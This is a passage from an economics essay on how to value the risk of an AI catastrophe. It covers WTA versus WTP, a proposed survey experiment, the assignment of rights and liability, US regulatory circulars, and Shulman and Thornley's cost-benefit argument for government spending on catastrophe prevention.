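Everyone would read about the same two futures. In one, advanced AI doubles incomes and halves deaths from cancer and heart disease, but there is a one-time chance during the coming year that it kills everyone. In the other there is no advanced AI and no such chance, and incomes and medicine improve at their usual pace. Researchers would then assign people at random to one of three starting points:

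- One group imagines living without advanced AI and decides whether to adopt it.
- Another imagines already having AI's higher incomes and better health, with the dangerous year still to come, and decides whether to keep it.
- A third has neither future yet and simply chooses between them, like the choosers in the mug experiments.

Each person would see one level of risk, such as 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 5 in 100 or 20 in 100, and answer yes or no. The cutoff for each group is the risk at which half of its members would take the future with AI. This copies the method Brynjolfsson and colleagues used for chatbots, with probabilities in place of dollars. Researchers would need about 400 people per group at each level of risk to have a good chance of detecting a difference between, say, 40 and 50 percent acceptance, or about 6,000 people for three groups and five levels.

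In a follow-up question, researchers would ask people who turned AI down whether they would accept any risk, however small, and people who kept it whether any risk would make them give it up. Researchers should report refusals to trade at any level of risk separately instead of recording them as cutoffs of 0 or 100 percent, because a few such refusals could otherwise create or hide a large gap in the averages.

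A consistent chooser would have the same cutoff in all three groups, even if the risk was large, because each group chooses between the same two futures. Any gap between the groups would therefore need an explanation other than consistent preferences. This is a big advantage over asking for sums of money, where researchers would first have to use an uncertain utility curve to subtract the gap that consistent preferences produce.

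Loss aversion with λ = 2 predicts the pattern from the earlier example. If choosers accept a 2 percent risk, the group without AI should accept 1 percent and the group with AI should accept 4 percent. Further random variations could test the other explanations.

| Explanation | What researchers would change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | The starting world, and in extra groups the size of a risk that people price in money | Equal cutoffs in the three groups, with a money ratio near 1 for small risks that rises for large ones |
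| Loss aversion | The starting world | The lowest cutoff without AI and the highest with it, whatever information people receive |
| Caution | Whether people first see clear information about what the benefits would mean for someone like them | A much smaller gap among those who see it |
| Responsibility for harm | Whether people cast the deciding vote or judge a decision that others have made | A smaller gap among those who only judge |
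| Refusal to trade safety | Nothing, but researchers analyse refusals separately | Little or no gap among people who name a cutoff |
| Misunderstanding | Whether people practise on simpler choices and get feedback | A smaller gap after practice |

More than one of these results could appear at once, and their sizes would then show how much each explanation contributes. Researchers could also tell some members of the group without AI that it will certainly arrive unless people vote against it. If those members accepted nearly as much risk as the group that has AI, their expectations would be setting the starting point, as Kőszegi and Rabin propose.

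The weakness of this design is that people have to imagine their starting point. A paragraph about higher incomes and better medicine may not make them feel that they already have these things, and people who use chatbots every day may find it hard to imagine a world without AI. If all three groups gave the same cutoff, it could mean that the starting point doesn't matter or that the description failed to change it. A smaller experiment with real consequences could help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could extend the earlier test, in which a random half of a group receives an AI tool, by asking those people what risk of losing their participation fee they would take to keep the tool for another month. People without the tool would say what risk they would take to get it for a month. If a gap appeared there but not for the imagined futures, the likely reason would be that the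 description failed to change people's starting point.

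## Which question suits which policy decision

An experiment could show that people accept a 1 percent risk when they start without AI and a 4 percent risk when they start with it. A government deciding whether to allow a 2 percent risk would still have to choose between the two answers, and economists and lawyers disagree about how. Some use the law to set the starting point, and some use people's expectations. Others always use willingness to pay because it is lower, and still others regard most of the gap as a mistake and try to remove it.

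### Who holds the right

Suppose an AI system would bring its developers $6 billion but also endanger the public. Together, people would pay $3 billion to prevent the danger but would demand $10 billion to allow it. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies could produce roughly these amounts. With a VSL of $10 million, 330 million Americans would pay $3.3 billion to remove that chance. If they demanded 3.28 times as much to accept it, Tunçel and Hammitt's overall average, they would want $10.8 billion.

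If the law gives the public a right to be free of the danger, the developers have to buy permission. They can offer at most $6 billion, but the public wants $10 billion, so the system stays blocked. If the law instead gives developers the right to launch, the public has to buy them out. That would take at least $6 billion, but people would pay only $3 billion, so the system goes ahead.

According to the Coase theorem, the law's choice of who owns the right should make no difference if bargaining costs nothing, because whoever values the right more will keep it or buy it. As Hoffman and Spitzer note, the theorem assumes that owning a right does not change how much a person values it. Here the public values safety at $10 billion if it owns the right and at $3 billion if it doesn't, and the developers' $6 billion lies in between.

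Cost-benefit analysis cannot settle who should hold the right, because the analyst has to know who holds it before calculating the net benefit. An analyst who assumes that the public holds it counts the danger as a $10 billion cost, finds a net loss of $4 billion and recommends blocking the system. If the analyst assumes instead that developers hold it, the cost is $3 billion, and the net gain of $3 billion leads to a recommendation to launch. Hoffman and Spitzer find the same circularity in a dispute over a smelter. Scrubbers would cost the smelter $500, and a neighbour would pay $100 for the cleaner air but demand $1,000 to give it up. Installing the scrubbers produces a net loss of $400 if the smelter has the right to pollute, and a net gain of $500 if the neighbour has a right to clean air.

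Economists often justify cost-benefit analysis with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Launching the AI system fails this test because the developers' $6 billion gain cannot cover the $10 billion the public would require in compensation. Once the system is running, shutting it down also fails, because the public would pay only $3 billion and the developers would lose $6 billion. The test therefore favours the status quo in both cases.

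One proposed solution, which Hoffman and Spitzer attribute to the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, is to give the right to whoever would value owning it most. In the example, that is the public, which would value it at $10 billion. Hoffman and Spitzer ask why this comparison should decide anything. The rule also favors whichever side has the larger gap between what it would pay for the right and what it would accept to give it up. If the system's users would demand $20 billion to give up the right once they had it, the right would go to the people who want the launch, even though the danger was the same.

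The choice of measure matters only when the developers' gain lies between $3 billion and $10 billion. Below $3 billion the system should not go ahead, and above $10 billion it should, whoever holds the right. Analysts can therefore calculate both figures and look for another reason to choose between them only when they lead to different decisions. One such reason is how easily the parties can bargain. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested assigning rights in whatever way makes the best outcome easiest to reach. A few AI companies could make an offer to the public more easily than millions of people could collect money to buy the companies off, which favours giving the right to the public.

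### Four rules for choosing a measure

According to *Contingent Valuation*, a review of surveys that price goods not sold in markets, the appropriate measure depends on who holds the property right. This rule works well where the law is settled. If a company needs people's permission to expose them to a danger, those people are sellers and the measure is WTA. If the company already has a right to operate, the people are buyers and the measure is WTP. The rule doesn't help a legislature writing the first law on a new danger, because the legislature is deciding who will hold the right.

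In Hoffman and Spitzer's account, the economist Jack Knetsch would use WTA for any benefit people have now, such as clean air, whether or not they have a legal right to it. He would then discount the amount if they are not sure of keeping the benefit. Hoffman and Spitzer suggest that one way to do this is to weight WTA by the chance that a court would uphold the right, and WTP by the chance that it would not. In the AI example, if the public has a 60 percent chance of winning in court, its safety is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = $7.2 billion, which is more than the developers' gain. With a 30 percent chance, it is worth $5.1 billion, which is less. The public's safety and the developers' gain are worth the same when the chance is about 43 percent.

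That version is circular again if the court is waiting for the valuation before it rules. Knetsch can avoid the circularity by using people's expectations instead of their legal prospects, but Hoffman and Spitzer see problems with that too. People have a reason to misstate their expectations if money depends on them. Their honest expectations may also conflict, and an official who prefers one person's to another's needs a moral argument. With AI, for example, one person expects to go on living without the danger while another expects the cure.

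A simpler rule is to use WTP everywhere. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on how to value natural resources damaged by oil spills. They recommended asking people what they would pay to prevent the damage, not what compensation they would require, because WTP is the conservative choice, giving a lower but more reliable figure. The entitlement rule would have pointed to WTA, since the public arguably had a right to an unspoiled coast before any spill.

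Willingness to pay (WTP) is conservative in the sense that it is unlikely to overestimate damages. When a regulator is deciding how much protection to require, though, a low value for safety limits spending by leaving people less protected. WTP does have the advantage that the public can afford it, since nobody can pay more than they have, while the sums people demand for accepting a risk can add up to more than the whole economy produces.

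Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, gives a different reason for using WTP. He argues that neither rational behaviour nor income effects can explain how much more people demand than they would pay, and that agencies should use WTP unless they can document that a WTA figure is valid. On this view the excess is an error, and a policy that included it would give people something they would not want if they thought clearly.

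Removing the whole gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay is reasonable for small risks, because consistent preferences produce almost no gap there. For a large risk, it would also remove the part of the gap that consistent preferences do produce. The person with λ = 2 who faces a 5 percent risk of catastrophe would demand a raise of 171 percent to accept it and would give up 13 percent of her consumption to remove it. Correcting for loss aversion would lower the first figure to 46 percent and raise the second to 23 percent. An agency that used her stated 13 percent would therefore undervalue the risk by almost half when deciding whether to remove it, and by much more when deciding whether to impose it.

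The correction also requires knowing which part of the gap is an error. A person who asks for more because she does not want to endanger her neighbours is expressing a moral view, and she may hold it just as firmly after thinking it over. Viscusi and the economist Ted Gayer have proposed that before regulators rely on evidence of a bias, they should ask whether the people studied faced similar stakes, had similar chances to learn, understood the question, answered consistently and had a real incentive to answer well. No survey about AI catastrophe would pass this test, which is a reason not to treat either the amounts people demand or the amounts they offer to pay as precise.

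### What US agencies use

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal agencies' economic analyses, sets out its instructions for analyzing regulations in Circular A-4. The version in force dates from September 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), an executive order issued in January 2025, directed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. Cordes (2026) again argued for an update in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

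Under the 2003 circular, WTP is generally the preferred measure. Agencies may also use WTA, and the circular treats the two as comparable when a change is small and people have reasonably close substitutes for what they gain or lose. An AI catastrophe would meet neither condition. The circular therefore gives some support to an agency that wants to use WTA for a large AI risk, but doesn't explain how to do it. The draft of the 2023 version went a little further by treating the two measures as equally valid, which Viscusi objected to.

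A separate circular, A-94, covers spending programmes such as research grants. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also withdrew its 2023 version and reinstated the October 1992 version, which bases benefits on willingness to pay. Neither circular binds Congress or the courts, so they would not determine who holds the right to be free of an AI risk.

Agencies also have to choose a baseline, the world they compare a policy with. Viscusi recommends the status quo unless there is credible evidence that the future will differ from it. This would stop an agency from assuming miracle cures to make a safety rule look expensive, or from assuming a catastrophe without evidence. But for a technology that changes every few months, the status quo is probably the least likely future, and people disagree about the evidence for what will replace it.

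### Five decisions about AI

The rules often give conflicting results when an agency applies them to actual decisions. The table leaves out correcting for error because an analyst can try that with either measure.

| Decision | Following the law | Following expectations | Always using WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing a new high-risk system | WTA if exposure needs permission, WTP if companies may launch freely | WTA for people who expect to stay safe | What people would pay to keep the system out |
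| Funding safety research from taxes | WTP, unless the state owes people this protection | WTP for people who already expect the danger | What people would pay for a lower risk |
| Withdrawing services in use | WTA only if users have a right to the service | WTA for the service | What users would pay to keep it |
| Reducing a risk imposed without consent | WTA if the exposure was unlawful | WTP once people have got used to it | What victims would pay for relief |
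| Setting liability | No answer until the law assigns the right | WTA if victims expected to be safe | What victims would have paid for more care |

When a company asks to launch a new system with some chance of catastrophe, WTA is the better measure because the public is not yet exposed to the risk and nobody depends on the system. Refusal also leaves room for a safer version later, while a catastrophic launch cannot be undone. Since the system's benefits are more or less fixed, the practical question is the highest risk people would accept in return for them. Most Americans seem to think they hold the right to refuse that risk, judging by the 82 percent who told the AI Policy Institute that companies should wait until they can show they can control the system.

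One objection, suggested by Bostrom's comparison with surgery, is that people who are already ill have something to lose from a refusal. Another is that a rival may launch a similar system anyway. Refusing one licence would then remove little danger, and it would make no sense to ask what people would charge to leave a safe world that is no longer available. A licensing body could deal with both objections and still ask a WTA question by describing what would happen after a refusal, including deaths from disease and the danger from rivals, and then asking how much extra risk is acceptable.

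Tax-funded safety research calls for WTP because taxpayers give up money in return for a lower risk. A tax above the amount they would pay leaves them worse off by their own judgment. WTP is also more reliable because it depends much less than WTA on which utility curve an economist chooses. The objection is that taxpayers did not create the danger. If AI companies did, they would keep the profits while the public paid for the remedy. The government could instead fund the research through a levy on developers. Even then, WTP would be a useful minimum, because a project that is worth its cost when valued at WTP is also worth it at the higher WTA.

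Withdrawing a service that people already use takes something away from them, so the service should be valued at their WTA. Politicians may feel pressure over such losses even without a survey. Hoffman and Spitzer suggest that if voters care more about losses than gains, this could explain why closing a factory or a military base causes more anger than failing to open one. Withdrawal also makes users safer, and that safety should be valued at WTP if they knew of the danger when they took up the service, or at WTA if the danger came to light later. With a WTA/WTP ratio of 3.28, a newly discovered danger would need to be less than a third as large as a known one to justify giving up the service.

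Valuing services at WTA rewards companies for launching early. A company that would have failed to get a licence could release its system first, wait until people relied on it, and then cite how much compensation they would demand to give it up. Regulators could prevent some of this by granting licences that expire, so that users don't expect the service to last. They could also refuse to count users' attachment to anything a company released unlawfully, although those users would feel the loss just as much and would have done nothing wrong.

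People who never agreed to a risk have a claim to WTA even after they have lived with the risk for years. Suppose a company has been running a dangerous system for ten years, and a new safety rule would reduce the danger to people who have never used it. Because they are already exposed, an interviewer would normally ask what they would pay for the improvement. But that treats the company's past conduct as if it gave the company a right to continue. The alternative is to ask how much they would want in return for going without the rule. In Viscusi and Huber's water survey, people asked for 1.8 times as much to forgo a reduction in illness as they would pay to get one, well below the 4.6 times they demanded to accept more illness. So using WTA in this way may not raise the value of safety as much as one might fear.

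Placing a higher value on safety from imposed AI risks than from other risks could lead to more deaths. Suppose an agency values safety at $32.8 million a life for imposed AI risks and $10 million for other risks. It would approve an AI rule that costs $30 million for each life it saves and reject a road safety rule that costs $12 million, even though the same money would save two and a half times as many lives on the roads. This objection is strong when both rules draw on the same public budget. It is weaker when the developer bears the cost of the AI rule, because its money would not otherwise have gone to road safety.

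The same problem arises in liability cases. Under one version of negligence law, a defendant is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Hoffman and Spitzer illustrate this with *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case in which a ball hit out of a cricket ground struck Bessie Stone outside her home. They suppose that a higher fence would have cost the club $100, and that Stone would have paid $50 to be free of the danger but demanded $150 to accept it. The club was therefore negligent if the court uses her $150 figure, but not if it uses her $50 figure. Hoffman and Spitzer see no obviously correct choice between the two. A court would face the same choice in deciding whether an AI company was negligent for skipping a safety test.

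For ordinary accidents, courts could reasonably use a single value close to the VSL. The risks are small, a consistent person's WTP and WTA are nearly equal, and damages based on what people demand in surveys could drive useful products off the market. For a large danger imposed on strangers, WTA is the better measure because the victims had no chance to refuse. Richard Markovits, whom Hoffman and Spitzer cite, thinks cost-benefit analysis can help a legislature make policy but is inappropriate where fairness, justice or settled expectations decide who holds a right, as they do in many lawsuits. A legislature could make developers pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. Courts would then not have to judge whether a skipped precaution was worth its cost, but they would still have to value the harm.

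### When nobody is left to pay

Liability cannot work in the usual way for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue, inherit the damages or pay them. Compulsory insurance would not help either. An insurer would have reason to charge a reckless developer more for the risk of disasters that people survive, but not for the risk of extinction, because it would never have to pay that claim.

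Compensation therefore has to be for running the risk, and people have to agree on it beforehand. On the curve with γ = 2, someone who consumes $40,000 a year would want about $2,600 more each year to accept a one-time 1 percent chance of extinction. Paying that to 330 million Americans would cost about $850 billion a year, more than four times the $183 billion that Nguyen estimates AI tools are worth to American users. These payments would also leave out the other 96 percent of the people exposed.

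A government could charge developers an advance fee for each one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe they create. Counting only Americans, the fee would be $3.3 billion with a VSL of $10 million, or $10.8 billion if people demand 3.28 times as much to accept the risk as they would pay to avoid it. The fee would give developers a reason to make systems safer even though nobody could sue them for the worst outcome. But someone would have to estimate each system's risk, and such estimates differ by far more than a factor of 3.28, so the choice of estimate would usually affect the fee more than the choice between WTP and WTA.

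### A veto, or more say for the rich

Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. If 999,999 people would accept a risk for $1,000 each and one person would refuse any sum, the total compensation required is infinite and the system cannot go ahead. Some people with consistent preferences probably do have an unlimited WTA for a large enough risk, so the problem would remain even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Strict consent would also block activities such as driving and flying, which put bystanders at risk.

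One way to avoid this problem is to hold a vote on whether the benefits justify the risk, in which a refusal at any price counts as one vote against rather than an infinite cost. But the majority can then expose the minority to a danger that no payment would make up for. A higher threshold, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, protects more of the people who object, but also makes it easier for a minority to deny everyone else a cure.

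Under a willingness-to-pay rule, influence depends on wealth. Viscusi notes that agencies often assume the value people place on their own safety rises in proportion to income. If so, someone with ten times the income would pay ten times as much to prevent the same catastrophe, and adding up payments would give her ten times the weight, even though both people would lose their lives. Paying people for their consent does not solve this, because poorer people would also accept danger for less. If a majority's agreement were enough, a developer could save money by buying it from the poorer half of the population.

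Agencies reduce the bias by using the same VSL for everyone, which Viscusi supports as a way of treating lives equally. By his figures, the average VSL is 1.9 times what workers at the 10th percentile of income would pay for their own safety, and 1.4 times at the 25th percentile. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* supports a broader remedy, counting each dollar a poor person gains or loses more heavily than a rich person's. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 circular kept a recommendation to use such weights. Viscusi considers them arbitrary and a departure from testing whether a policy is efficient.

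For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, a single VSL treats the risk fairly enough, because it counts all lives the same, but it doesn't account for who receives the benefits. If a new system's gains went mainly to its shareholders, their total could exceed the value placed on the risk even though most people bore that risk and gained little. Distributional weights would lower the value of those gains, and so would a rule that everyone must share in them before a launch goes ahead.

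### Spending what citizens would pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that willingness to pay alone can justify a lot of government protection. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war) into a total risk of at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is the same in every decade. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an American's chance of dying this way in the next ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

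They then price a package of measures, including better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. It would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they think it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is ordinary cost-benefit analysis:

- A 0.1-point reduction lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
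- With a VSL of $7 million, the bottom of the U.S. Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes even on these deliberately unfavourable assumptions. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on the interests of future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the risk reduction. With that estimate, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

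At most $10 billion of the package goes to AI. On the unfavourable assumptions, that spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. Shulman and Thornley don't calculate this figure separately, and their case for the 0.1-point reduction also rests largely on measures against pandemics and nuclear war. But the required reduction is so small that to reject this spending, someone would have to think the research almost useless or the risk from AI very small.

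Shulman and Thornley rely on what citizens would pay for political as well as economic reasons. Some philosophers hold that the loss of all future generations would outweigh almost any sacrifice by people now. Shulman and Thornley think a government that acted on this view would have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and regulate new technology so tightly that people missed out on cures. It would soon lose the support of most voters. Policy based on WTP tends not to take much more from people than the protection is worth to them, so a democracy could adopt it and keep it. They also think it would lower the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by almost as much as the more demanding policy would.

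The argument avoids the usual trouble with large risks because, although it starts from a 1 percent danger, it prices a reduction of only 0.055 percentage points. For changes that small, a consistent person's WTP and WTA are nearly the same. The argument is weaker if a VSL taken from wages measures what workers demand to accept danger. If people would pay only 1/3.28 as much, the $646 billion would fall to $197 billion and the package would fail on the unfavourable assumptions, though it would still pass with a 0.5-point reduction. Actual voters may also value protection less than the VSL implies. At the $0.75 million per life that Chevalier inferred from spending on asteroid defence, 181,500 lives would be worth only $136 billion.

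People exposed to a danger without their consent may be owed more protection than they would pay for. The amount they would pay depends on how much money they can spare as well as how much they want to be safe. The neighbours of a leaking chemical plant, for example, seem to deserve more protection than they could afford to buy from its owner. An asteroid has no owner, so the people it threatens have to fund their own defence, but a dangerous AI system has developers who chose to build it. On this view, a government should provide at least the protection that WTP supports, and the developers owe the public whatever further safety people would need before agreeing to the risk.

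Shulman and Thornley's calculation is compatible with that view if governments use it to decide what to spend and use a different rule to decide what to permit. A government could fund every safety measure that passes a cost-benefit test at WTP, recover the money from developers, and still refuse to license a system whose remaining risk exceeded what the public would accept. People outside the deciding country pose a harder problem. Shulman and Thornley count protection for foreigners as a further reason to act, and suggest that other governments could share the cost. Viscusi wants agencies to treat benefits to the United States as primary and also report global benefits where they matter. But an American licence for a system that could kill everyone would expose about 8 billion people who have no vote in the United States, and neither American taxpayers' WTP nor American voters' WTA measures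 what those people would accept.
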